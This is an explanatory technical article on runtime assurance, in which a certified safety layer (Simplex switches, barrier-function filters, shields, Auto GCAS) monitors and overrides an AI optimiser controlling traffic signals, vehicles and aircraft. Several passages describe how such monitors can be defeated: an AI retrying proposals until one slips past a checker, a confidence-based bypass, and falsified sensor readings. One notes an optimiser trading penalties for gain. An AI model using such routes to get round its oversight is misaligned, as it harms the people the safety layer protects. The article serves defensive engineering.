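# AI Optimisers Under Certified Safety Layers: How Runtime Assurance Works and How to Classify the Combined System

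## An AI optimiser under a separate safety layer

Runtime assurance is a way to build a control system in which an unproven component controls the machine, while a simpler, trusted component can overrule it at any moment. Engineers use it where an AI program could run a machine faster or more cheaply than conventional software, but nobody can show it will never do something dangerous.

At a crossroads with traffic lights, for example, an AI program can read the vehicle detectors in the road and choose how long each approach gets a green light, to keep total waiting time low. The program has no direct connection to the lamps. It sends its choices to a signal controller, which holds a table of the movements that must never have green together. If the program requests a green that conflicts with one already showing, the controller does not light it. If bad requests persist, or requests stop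 arriving, the controller runs a fixed timing plan instead.

The AI program here is the performance layer, which proposes actions to optimise something. The controller is the safety layer, a separate, certified component that can block, change or replace those proposals. The limits it enforces form the safety envelope. Inside the safety layer, the monitor compares each request with the limits, and the fixed timing plan is the fallback, the simpler behaviour that takes over when the monitor intervenes. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of NASA recommendations for civil aviation, adds a switch between the layers and a function that makes sure the monitor and the fallback receive trustworthy inputs.

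At a crossroads, the monitor's check is close to a table lookup. Elsewhere it is harder, because an action that is harmless now can make an accident unavoidable a few seconds later. A train travelling at 160 km/h, 200 metres from a red signal, has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop before the signal. The monitor therefore has to check whether the system will stay in a recoverable state, one from which the fallback can still keep it safe.

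### Why a learned controller is hard to certify

Certification is the formal acceptance, by a regulator or an accredited body, of evidence that a product meets a safety standard. Authorities can keep a product off the market or order an operation to stop if this evidence is missing, as Lundteigen explains in *Functional Safety* (2026), a Norwegian university text. An integrity level is a grade that sets how reliable a safety function must be, based on the harm its failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, a table from the equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs gives the maximum as one dangerous failure in 10 demands at SIL 1, one in 100 at SIL 2, one in 1,000 at SIL 3 and one in 10,000 at SIL 4. For a function that acts more often, the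 limit is given in dangerous failures per hour.

Besides meeting the numerical target, designers must build in tolerance of hardware faults, follow a development process that keeps design errors out, and continue collecting failure data once the system is running. Civil aviation has its own scale for software, with Level A the strictest.

A learned controller fits badly into this process. In conventional safety software, an engineer writes down each requirement, and a reviewer can trace it to the code that meets it and back again. The timing program at the crossroads can't be traced this way, because its behaviour comes from numerical weights that training adjusted until the simulated queues got shorter, and no particular weight corresponds to "give the side road a turn". Mathematical proof is not an easy alternative. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical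 Systems with Foundation Models*, report severe problems of scale and specification when engineers try to verify large AI models directly.

That leaves testing, which covers only the situations somebody thought to test. A program that has handled ten thousand ordinary rush hours may behave differently when a burst water main closes two approaches. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, a talk from the aerospace supplier Collins, Cofer (2020) describes assurance as showing both that things work and that there are no surprises.

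Showing by testing alone that the program is safe enough would also take a long time. The loosest limit in IEC 61508 for a safety function that works continuously is 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System* reproduces this figure from official guidance. To support it from testing alone, at 95% confidence, a team needs roughly 300,000 hours without a dangerous failure, which means 34 years at one junction or one year at 34 junctions. If the developers then retrain the program on new traffic data, strictly speaking the count starts again, because those hours are evidence about the old weights.

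This may not last. Lundteigen recalls that in the 1980s many engineers doubted whether programmable controllers belonged in safety systems. They worried that software faults could stay hidden for long periods and that code was too easy to change. IEC 61508 followed in 1998, after years of joint work by industry. Aviation bodies are now working on learned components. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for mission-critical engineering, cites guidance from the European and US aviation authorities and a joint process standard still in development. Runtime assurance lets engineers use a learned controller without first settling how to certify it.

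### The Simplex architecture

The pattern comes from a problem unrelated to AI. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University were looking at factories whose managers did not dare update the software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant whose research department had found a way to raise yield and quality with a minor change to the control code. The line manager refused the change because the last attempt to modify that code had brought the whole process down.

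Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote did not make upgrades both effective and safe, a problem the developers of the Simplex architecture called the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the improvement, but if they upgrade the majority, a bug in the new version can bring down the system. Simplex instead let new software control the plant while the plant's behaviour stayed within set limits, with a trusted controller ready to take over. Its developers demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it, and invited the audience to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that such changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

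Sha turned this into a general principle in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. According to Foo's slides on the paper, its central claim is that reliability depends less on having diverse versions of a component than on having a simple, reliable core that handles the critical functions. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation supervised by Sha, describes the resulting system as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of another.

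Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle using the example of sorting a list. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct but not that a fast one is. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. They set a timer and check whether the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct no matter who wrote the fast program, and it would still be correct if a person sorted the list by hand in the fast program's place.

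Physical control seldom allows such a clean check, because there may be no way to tell whether a command to a motor or a rudder is right. Sha instead checks the state that the command would produce. If that state might lie outside the margin that the simple controller can handle, the system rejects the command; otherwise it accepts it, right or wrong. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal controller is complex software written for that aircraft. This controller should keep the plane inside the region that a second controller, based on the much older control laws of the 747, can stabilise.

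### Penalties, alarms and AI checkers

Developers often try to make an AI program safe by penalising bad behaviour in training. The timing program could lose a thousand points each time it proposes conflicting greens in the simulator. Such proposals would then become rare in traffic like the simulated traffic, but with the penalty alone, nothing would stop a bad proposal from reaching the lamps at a real junction. A program that maximises its total score will also propose conflicting greens whenever the gain in traffic flow outweighs the penalty. The safety layer blocks them whatever the gain. The penalty is still useful because it reduces how often the safety layer has to step in.

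In *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, Slagel, White and colleagues distinguish a monitor that simply alerts a person from runtime assurance, which builds the monitor into a system to give some guarantee about the whole. Lundteigen likewise puts procedures for responding to alarms under organisational safety, separate from the automatic functions that integrity levels cover. Usage varies, however. Brat and Pai count a warning alarm among the possible responses of a runtime assurance system, and ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), an industry standard intended mainly for drones, even allows a person to act as the fallback. Where a design relies on a person in this way, the safety case has to include how quickly and reliably that person reacts.

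A second AI that checks the first is also not a safety layer in the Simplex sense. Duplicate or redesigned copies are still open to correlated faults, according to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), and such faults are common in learned components. For example, two networks trained on similar data can both misread the same unusual scene.

Retrying can also defeat a checker, even when its mistakes are independent, as Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*. Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a dangerous action 5% of the time, and the AI responds to each rejection by proposing something else, as many planning programs do. If every proposal is dangerous and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ proposals gets through is $1-(1-0.05)^k$, which is 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. Correlated errors can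 slow this growth, but the 5% figure alone guarantees nothing about a system that retries. They propose that the monitor compute the whole set of permitted actions from the system's state and ensure that the set contains no unsafe action. Retrying then gives the AI no advantage, just as a table of conflicting greens rejects a forbidden combination however many times it is requested.

### The separation argument and its five conditions

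The appeal of the arrangement lies in a claim about change, the separation argument. It runs as follows:

1. The performance layer can cause harm only through the actions it proposes.
2. Every proposal passes through the safety layer, which carries it out only if the system will still be in a recoverable state afterwards.
3. From any recoverable state, the fallback can keep the system safe.
4. So a system that starts in a recoverable state stays safe under any series of proposals. Each accepted proposal leads to another recoverable state, and each rejected one hands control to the fallback.
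5. Safety therefore rests on the safety layer alone, and developers can retrain or replace the performance layer without certifying it again.

Wan and colleagues prove a version of this with probabilities. Over a whole period of operation,

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_t \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

Here $\Gamma$ bounds the chance that the true state ever falls outside the monitor's range of possible states. Each $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the chance that, at step $t$, the monitor's computation permits an action that is not safe throughout that range. It is zero if the computation is a fixed rule with no randomness that enforces safety throughout the range. The last term, $\eta$, is the remaining risk from the design stage, such as the risk that the proof about the fallback does not hold. No term refers to the AI, and the bound holds even if somebody replaces the AI mid-run with a hostile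 program that has access to the system's true state.

A real installation has to meet five conditions before it can rely on this result. The first is that the envelope must cover the harm in question, because the theorem is only about violations of the stated contract. A table of conflicting greens, for example, deals with collisions between crossing streams of traffic, but not with a signal program that leaves pedestrians waiting so long that they cross on red, or one that lets a queue grow back over a railway crossing.

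The monitor must be able to determine the plant's true state. Sha and colleagues assumed in 1995 that this state was observable. Wan and colleagues consider an action that is safe in one state and unsafe in another, when the sensors give identical readings in both. They show that a monitor that permits the action at most 1% of the time in the unsafe state can permit it at most 1% of the time in the safe state. More readings of the same kind do not help. The designer has to rule out the unsafe state in advance, use only actions that are safe in both states, or hand control to the fallback.

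The fallback must be safe and must start in time. Slagel and colleagues' guarantee depends on the monitor detecting trouble early enough for the trusted controller to correct it. Brat and Pai recommend that developers verify the fallback from every state in which the monitor might trigger it, not just from normal operation.

The performance layer must not be able to bypass the safety layer. In the 1995 design, the safety unit handled all communication between the application software and the outside, so that it could lock that software in a safe state. A direct wire to the actuator is an obvious bypass. Less obviously, faulty application code could use up the processor's time, so Sha and colleagues suggested giving the safety unit higher priority. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that skips the check whenever the AI reports high confidence, which would let an AI that always reports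 high confidence avoid every check.

Finally, the safety layer must be reliable enough for the demand rate the AI creates, which is how often the layer has to step in to prevent harm. The theorem assumes a gate that always carries out its rule, but a real gate has components that fail. Suppose the layer fails on one demand in 100, the limit for SIL 2. If an old controller creates a dangerous situation once in ten years, harm occurs about once in 1,000 years. An optimiser that works closer to the edge of the envelope might create one such situation a year, and harm would then occur about once in 100 years, even though the certified layer is unchanged.

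For this reason, IEC 61508 still requires some evidence about the uncertified controller. Under the guidance that Omron reproduces, a control system can stay outside the safety classification only if its designers assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour and show that the system achieves the rate they assumed. They must also identify its foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep it separate and independent from the safety systems. Retraining could change the failure rate, so the need for this evidence is hard to reconcile with the freedom that separation is supposed to provide.

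The aviation documents differ on how much of that freedom to grant. ASTM presents runtime assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time, and its 2021 revision lets developers upgrade the unassured function after certification with few changes to the approval. Brat and Pai would still require developers to assure the AI component, because they must show that the integrated system is safe, and its parts may interact in hazardous ways. If all five conditions held exactly, assuring the component would add nothing to the bound that Wan and colleagues prove. Its practical value depends on how confident a designer can be that the conditions hold.

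## How the safety layer decides when to intervene

The monitor has to act before the system leaves its recoverable states. To find the last moment when it can do so, engineers sort the system's possible states into two sets.

### Safe states and recoverable states

The safe set contains every state that currently breaks no safety rule. For a vehicle approaching an obstacle, it contains every combination of distance and speed in which the vehicle has not hit the obstacle. The recoverable set contains only the safe states from which the fallback could keep the vehicle in the safe set indefinitely.

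Authors name the two sets differently. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, reserve "safe set" for the smaller set and call the larger one the constraint set. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, says that applied work often confuses the two, and that a monitor that waits until the system reaches the edge of the larger set always acts too late.

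Suppose a vehicle travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h), its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the moment the brakes take hold. The distance it needs is

$$d = v\,t_{\text{delay}} + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{20^2}{2 \times 5} = 10 + 40 = 50 \text{ m}.$$

The state is recoverable at 51 metres but not at 49, even though the collision is still more than two seconds away. The same vehicle travelling at 40 m/s needs 180 metres to stop, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

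The recoverable set depends on the fallback and on the conditions in which it works. If the fallback could also steer around the obstacle, some states closer than 50 metres would be recoverable. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the vehicle at only 3 m/s², the required distance rises to 77 metres. A monitor that still used the dry-road figure would brake too late, and the vehicle would hit the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s.

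### The Simplex switch

The Simplex monitor chooses between two commands, the AI's and the fallback's. In the vehicle it works like this:

1. The AI proposes an acceleration.
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle will have reached by the next check if it carries out the proposal.
3. If that state is recoverable, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If not, the monitor discards the command and the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

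The prediction in step 2 matters because the AI keeps control until the next check. If the monitor checks ten times a second, a vehicle at a steady 20 m/s covers 2 metres between checks. The fallback must start at the last check before the 50-metre line, and that check may come as early as 52 metres.

The monitor can test whether a state is recoverable in two ways, which Hobbs and colleagues call explicit and implicit. In the explicit approach, engineers work out the set of recoverable states in advance and store it as a formula, like the one for braking distance, so the monitor only has to evaluate it. For complicated machines, though, this set is hard to compute, and approximations can leave out many recoverable states. In the implicit approach, the monitor simulates the fallback from the predicted state. It checks that the simulated machine breaks no rule and ends in a state it can maintain,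 such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aeroplane. This approach works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but errors in the model and the sensors matter more the further ahead the simulation runs.

### Handing control back

The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the AI. In the original Simplex design, a rejected controller stayed disabled until a person switched it back on, according to Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. That is reasonable in a factory testing an upgrade, but impractical for a delivery robot, which would need a technician after every close pass. If the monitor instead returns control as soon as the state is recoverable, the AI may steer straight back to the boundary, making the two controllers alternate rapidly. This wears out actuators and gives passengers a rough ride.

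Phan and colleagues return control to the AI only when the state is well inside the recoverable set. Their simulated rover needs 0.2 metres to brake from its top speed of 0.8 m/s. It must also stay 0.2 metres clear of obstacles, plus another centimetre to allow for the blind spots between its sensors. So at top speed, the fallback takes over when the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle. The AI regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover covers in five control steps at top speed.

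A simulated insulin pump uses a different rule, in which the monitor runs the AI forward in simulation and returns control only if it would not have to intervene again within a set period. Neither rule weakens the guarantee, because the monitor keeps checking every command after it returns control.

Neural Simplex also retrains the AI while the fallback is in control. The AI continues to propose commands, which the machine does not carry out, and a training program adjusts the AI's weights, with a large penalty for each unrecoverable proposal. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 rover runs, and those runs supplied about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the AI on its own from 1,000 random starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 runs and reached its target in 865. After retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 8 and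 reached its target in 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the results are weaker evidence of how the AI would perform on unfamiliar ground.

In another of their experiments, an AI was trained to control a simulated inverted pendulum. In one version, whenever the AI proposed an unrecoverable action, the training program substituted the fallback's action and trained the AI on that. The resulting controllers proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. Controllers that were instead penalised for proposing unrecoverable actions proposed none. A safety layer that silently corrects an AI during training can therefore produce an AI that keeps needing correction in service, which raises the demand rate.

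If the optimiser is retrained during operation, the safety case depends entirely on the separation argument, because nobody examines the new weights before they start to control the machine.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built the switch into two physical machines. Each has a single computer, which a program called a hypervisor divides into two isolated virtual machines. One runs the AI under ordinary Linux. The other runs the monitor and the fallback, and has the only connection to the motors.

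The first machine is a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm, which has to keep the rod upright. The AI is a small neural network with 769 adjustable weights. The monitor computes an instability index from the angles and speeds of the rod and arm. The index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of an ellipsoidal region of states from which the fallback should be able to restore balance. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands back control when it drops below 0.1. In a demonstration, the experimenters pushed the rod, the AI let it drift towards instability, and the fallback recovered it.

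Nesti and colleagues checked the ellipsoid by simulating the fallback from points around its edge while varying the model's parameters by 5%. They found no failures, but note that this kind of sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Their monitor also tests the current state instead of the predicted next one, although they acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set, and the omission caused no trouble in their tests. The control loop had to finish within 4 milliseconds, and the slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976. The monitor can also switch to the fallback when the AI's answer is late.

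The second machine is a wheeled rover that drives itself along a 20-metre course of corridors. A laser scanner measures the distance straight ahead and at 45 degrees to each side ten times a second. As obstacles get closer, the safety layer limits the speed to 1.5 m/s, then to 1 m/s, and finally stops the rover until a person confirms that it may continue. The experimenters drove the rover at a wall at close to its top speed of about 3 m/s, and it stopped in time. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the layer triggered a stop within one scan. They also simulated a cyberattack that doubled the AI's speed commands. The rover weaved more but finished the course, and the safety layer limited its speed in the bends.

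The side zones do not fully fit the separation argument, because the safety layer relies here on a property of the AI it is supposed to contain. The corridor is only about 2 metres wide, and larger side zones would have caused many false stops, so the designers kept them small. They justify this partly on the grounds that the AI's output cannot normally exceed 1 m/s. A replacement network that could command 3 m/s might need larger side zones. The simulated attack did remove the 1 m/s limit, and the rover stayed safe, but the tests were demonstrations and did not measure a failure rate. Three of the seven authors also have ties to Accelerat, which makes the hypervisor.

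### Checking the fallback at run time

A Simplex design still needs a proof that the fallback works from every recoverable state. For a vehicle braking in a straight line, the proof is a few lines of algebra. For a group of aircraft converging on the same point, it may be out of reach. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace it with a check that the monitor repeats at every step:

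1. The AI proposes its next command.
2. A planner, which takes the place of the fallback, draws up a complete plan that starts with this command and ends in a state that can safely continue for ever. For the vehicle, this could be "hold speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill and stay there".
3. The monitor simulates the plan. If the plan is safe throughout, the monitor stores it and carries out the first command.
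4. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the monitor carries out the next command of the last plan it stored.

The machine always has a plan that has already passed the check, so it stays safe even when the AI and the planner are both wrong. The proof assumes that the machine starts with a safe plan, and that the monitor never accepts an unsafe plan and has an accurate model of the machine.

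A monitor that rejected every new plan would also satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues prove a second one about when all the AI's commands go through unchanged. This is guaranteed if the AI proposes only recoverable commands, the planner finds a safe plan whenever one exists, and the monitor accepts every safe plan.

Black-Box Simplex was tested on simulated F-16s flying towards each other across a circle. The planner used neural networks compressed from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system designed for two aircraft. When the networks controlled three aircraft alone, two of the aircraft passed within 175 feet of each other, well inside the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With Black-Box Simplex and a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest pass was 1,602 feet with three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet with fifteen.

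A half-foot margin is enough only if the model is nearly perfect. In a simpler test with seven robots, Mehmood and colleagues added an allowance for sensor error or outside disturbances, and the check took about 2 milliseconds. For the aircraft, they describe only simulation without this allowance, which ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop simulated fifteen aircraft one after another, checking a one-minute plan would take about 16 seconds, but the controller has to choose every 2 seconds. The aircraft would stay safe on their stored plan during the check, but the AI would have no influence.

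### Barrier functions

With a Simplex switch, a vehicle drives normally up to the 50-metre line and then brakes at full force. A barrier-function filter starts earlier and changes the AI's command as little as possible. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) presents such a method, developed with cars in mind.

The filter needs a function $h$ that is positive inside the recoverable set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. For the vehicle, let $D$ be the distance that will remain when the next command takes effect, half a second from now. Then

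$$h = D - \frac{v^2}{2 \times 5}$$

is the distance left over after full braking. At 20 m/s and 90 metres from the obstacle, $D$ is 80 metres and $h$ is 40 metres.

The filter allows only commands that satisfy

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h.$$

The margin $h$ may shrink no faster than $\gamma h$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant chosen by the designer. At the edge, where $h = 0$, the margin may not shrink at all, so the vehicle cannot cross into the unrecoverable states.

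Among the commands that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the AI's proposal $u_{\text{AI}}$:

$$\min_u \; (u - u_{\text{AI}})^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h, \quad -5 \le u \le u_{\max}.$$

Engineers call this a quadratic program, and computers can solve it many times a second. For the vehicle it is simple enough to solve by hand. Since $D$ falls at the rate $v$, and $v$ changes at the rate $u$, the inequality becomes

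$$u \le 5\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

If the AI's acceleration is below this limit, the filter passes it on. Otherwise, the filter sends the limit instead. The table gives the limit for a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s, for a cautious and a less cautious choice of $\gamma$.

| Distance to obstacle | Margin $h$ | Highest acceleration allowed, $\gamma = 0.5$ per second | Highest acceleration allowed, $\gamma = 2$ per second |
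|---|---|---|---|
| 90 m | 40 m | 0 m/s² | +15 m/s² |
| 70 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² | +5 m/s² |
| 60 m | 10 m | −3.75 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| 50 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −5 m/s² |

If the AI tries to hold 20 m/s, the cautious filter begins to slow the vehicle at 90 metres and the other at 60. As $\gamma$ grows, the filter behaves more like the Simplex switch, which acts at 50 metres. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) observes that filters built on a precomputed set of states typically intervene only at the set's boundary. Its method turns such a set into a barrier function, so a designer can keep the set and still tune how early the filter acts.

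The quadratic program may have no solution. For example, if a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², the cautious filter has no solution at 60 metres and 20 m/s, where it requires at least 3.75 m/s². Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, study this conflict between safety and actuator limits and derive tests for linear systems that can confirm that a solution exists throughout a region of states. The vehicle's designer can avoid the problem by using the wet-road braking limit in $h$ from the start, but the vehicle will then brake earlier on dry roads. In Black-Box Simplex, the monitor can instead return to its stored plan whenever the planner finds no plan.

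### Shields

A barrier function suits commands that vary continuously, such as acceleration. If the AI chooses from a short list of actions, engineers can use a shield, which removes the forbidden ones. Suppose that once a second the AI chooses whether to gain 5 m/s, hold its speed or lose 5 m/s, and ignore the brake delay for simplicity. The designer builds the shield in advance:

1. List every combination of distance and speed, and mark those in which the vehicle has hit the obstacle.
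2. Mark every other state in which all three actions lead to a marked state. Repeat until there are no more to mark.
3. The unmarked states are recoverable. In each of them, delete the actions that lead to a marked state.

When the vehicle is 65 metres from the obstacle and travelling at 20 m/s, accelerating would leave it 42.5 metres away at 25 m/s. It would then need 62.5 metres to stop, so the shield removes that action. Holding speed would leave 45 metres, and the vehicle would need only 40 to stop, so the shield allows it. At 55 metres and the same speed, the shield allows only braking. The AI can choose freely from the allowed actions, or it can propose an action first and have the shield replace it if it is forbidden.

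According to Phan and colleagues, the standard method derives the shield from a formal safety specification and a model of the system, and it works only when the states and actions are finite in number. For a continuous machine, the designer has to divide the states into boxes. Two variables with 100 levels each give 10,000 boxes, a manageable number. The F-16 model has 16 variables for each aircraft, which would give 10³² boxes at 100 levels each. Shields therefore suit a traffic signal with a few phases better than an aircraft.

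### When the guarantee is independent of the AI

Wan and colleagues treat Simplex switches, barrier filters and shields as special cases of one scheme, in which the monitor computes a set of permitted actions and the AI may choose only from that set. An action is viable if it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to do its job. Their main theorem is about when a safety guarantee holds for every possible AI. It states that, for the worst possible AI, the probability of carrying out a non-viable proposal equals the probability that the permitted set contains a non-viable action.

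An AI that knows the true state can pick any bad action in the set, so the designer can limit the risk for every AI only by limiting the probability that the set contains a bad action. If it contains none, even a hostile AI cannot do harm through its proposals.

When a checker tests one proposal at a time, the chance that a dangerous action gets through can exceed the checker's error rate, because an AI that retries gets another try at passing the check with each candidate. With a 5% error rate, the chance stays at 5% if the errors always coincide, but rises to about 40% after 10 tries if they are independent. In the worst case, each candidate slips through in a different 5% of cases, and the chance reaches 50% after 10 tries and 100% after 20. A designer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to assume the worst case.

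Certifying the whole set restricts the AI more when the sensors are imprecise, because the monitor may then permit only actions that are viable in every state consistent with the readings. Suppose the vehicle's sensors measure distance to within 5 metres and speed to within 1 m/s. If they read 60 metres and 20 m/s, the true values could be 55 metres and 21 m/s, and the vehicle would need 54.6 metres to stop. It therefore has to start braking when the distance reading falls just below 60 metres, almost 10 metres earlier than with perfect sensors. In this scheme, better sensors give the AI more freedom without changing the safety guarantee.

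The error ranges must all hold at the same time. If a monitor uses 13 readings with independent errors, and each reading is within its range 95% of the time, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time.

When two states give identical readings, a monitor can permit an action no more often where it is safe than where it is unsafe. Wan and colleagues extend this limit to readings that differ only partly. Let $p$ be the probability that the monitor permits the action in the safe state and $r$ the probability that it permits it in the unsafe one. Let $\delta$ measure how far the readings differ between the states, from 0 when they are indistinguishable to 1 when they never overlap. Then

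$$p \le r + \delta.$$

The monitor decides from the readings, so its probability of permitting the action can differ between the two states by at most $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 0.5 and the designer accepts a 1% chance of permitting the action when it is unsafe, the monitor can permit it at most 51% of the time when it is safe. To raise that to 95% at the same risk, the designer needs sensors with a $\delta$ of at least 0.94.

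The theorem has two limits. Certifying the whole set is necessary for blocking every non-viable proposal, but a system can stay safe without it, because an action that lacks a certificate may still be harmless. The theorem also assumes a single gate between the AI and the machine, and Wan and colleagues expect that designers would have to redo the analysis for a system with several gates on separate channels.

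### Corrupted measurements

The sensors discussed so far are imprecise, but nobody falsifies their readings. In a mobile phone network, a program that balances the load between cells relies partly on reports from phones, and an attacker can send false reports from their own phones. Al-Eryani works out what a monitor needs when somebody can falsify some of its measurements.

If an attacker controls some of the sensor channels and the readings are otherwise free of noise, the monitor can guarantee safety without interrupting harmless operation only if the measurements still separate safe states from unsafe ones without any group of channels twice as large as the number the attacker controls. A vehicle with two distance sensors shows why the number is doubled. If one sensor reads 30 metres and the other 80, and one of them is false, the monitor cannot tell which. It needs a third sensor to identify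 the false reading.

When the condition fails, the monitor can still keep the system safe by acting on the worst state that fits the readings. However, the attacker can then trigger the fallback at will, and the network loses the benefit of the AI. Measurements that the attacker cannot influence, such as counters inside the base station, help a lot, and with enough of them the monitor doesn't need the phones' reports. Al-Eryani used a simplified six-cell model to calculate how many corrupted channels a network can tolerate, so the exact numbers would differ in a real network.

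### The cost of caution

Designers allow for brake delay, wet roads, sensor error and possible attack, and each allowance makes the layer intervene earlier. The loss of performance can be large. Suppose 5-metre vehicles travel in a lane at 20 m/s, each far enough back to stop even if the vehicle ahead stops instantly. The lane carries about 1,300 vehicles an hour if the monitor is set for braking of 5 m/s², but only about 880 if it is set for 3 m/s². Railways face the same trade-off when they set the braking curves that keep trains apart.

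Some of this lost performance comes from the method rather than the hazard. In one F-16 simulation with four aircraft, the neural networks alone kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart, far more than the required 1,500 feet, and sent them on wide detours. Mehmood and colleagues used the same networks as the planner in Black-Box Simplex and got a minimum separation of 1,600 feet with much smaller detours, because the monitor overrode the direct route only when the run-time check failed.

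Hobbs and colleagues suggest several ways to compare designs: how long the fallback is in control, how much it changes the command, how close to the boundary it acts, and how large the recoverable set is. The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the machine. If a lift door reopens when nobody is in the way, passengers lose a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid trapping someone. In an aircraft, a needless manoeuvre can ruin the mission, and a pilot who has experienced one may switch the system off.

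An unnecessary intervention can also be dangerous. A car that brakes at full force when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require that the layer's response to one hazard not break another safety rule, so a designer has to know what else is happening around the machine when the fallback takes over.

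## Aircraft: ground-collision avoidance and AI-flown fighters

Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a safety layer that takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Auto GCAS has a long service record, but the performance layer it overrides is a human pilot. AI programs have flown a modified F-16, the X-62A, in mock combat, though on far fewer flights and with safety pilots aboard.

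### How Auto GCAS recovers an aircraft

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

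The system works like this:

1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery started now.
2. It compares this path with the height of the ground, taken from a digital map on board, plus a safety buffer.
3. If the path clears the buffered terrain, the pilot keeps control.
4. If not, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g.
5. Once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, the pilot gets control back.

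Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, an Air Force account of the system, adds that it prompts the pilot to act before it takes over.

This is an implicit Simplex switch. It predicts the recovery path rather than the current course, because an aircraft diving at a hillside can still recover as long as it has room to pull out. The prediction therefore has to match how the aircraft flies. The FAA VAIL Project's *gcas details*, which describes how to build such systems, tells developers to fly or simulate the escape manoeuvre in various conditions and fit a model to the results. It says that verifying this model is critical to verifying the whole system.

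The F-16 version has only one recovery manoeuvre. Engineers could verify it in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their own training. A related system that prevents mid-air collisions chooses among nine manoeuvres.

### Staying out of the pilot's way

The developers of Auto GCAS set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because the system's own manoeuvre could create a danger that wasn't there before. A sudden 5 g climb while the aircraft is connected to a tanker, for example, could cause an accident. The system therefore stays inactive during aerial refuelling and landing, and when the aircraft is too slow or its nose is too high relative to the airflow to fly the manoeuvre safely. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, select smaller buffers for low flying, or turn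 the system off.

One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study of what counts as unnecessary, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The developers measured how much time was left at that point before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would already have acted by the time less than that remained, so an intervention then is not a nuisance. In a 45-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 220 metres of height in 1.5 seconds, and the system has to begin its recovery within those 220 metres.

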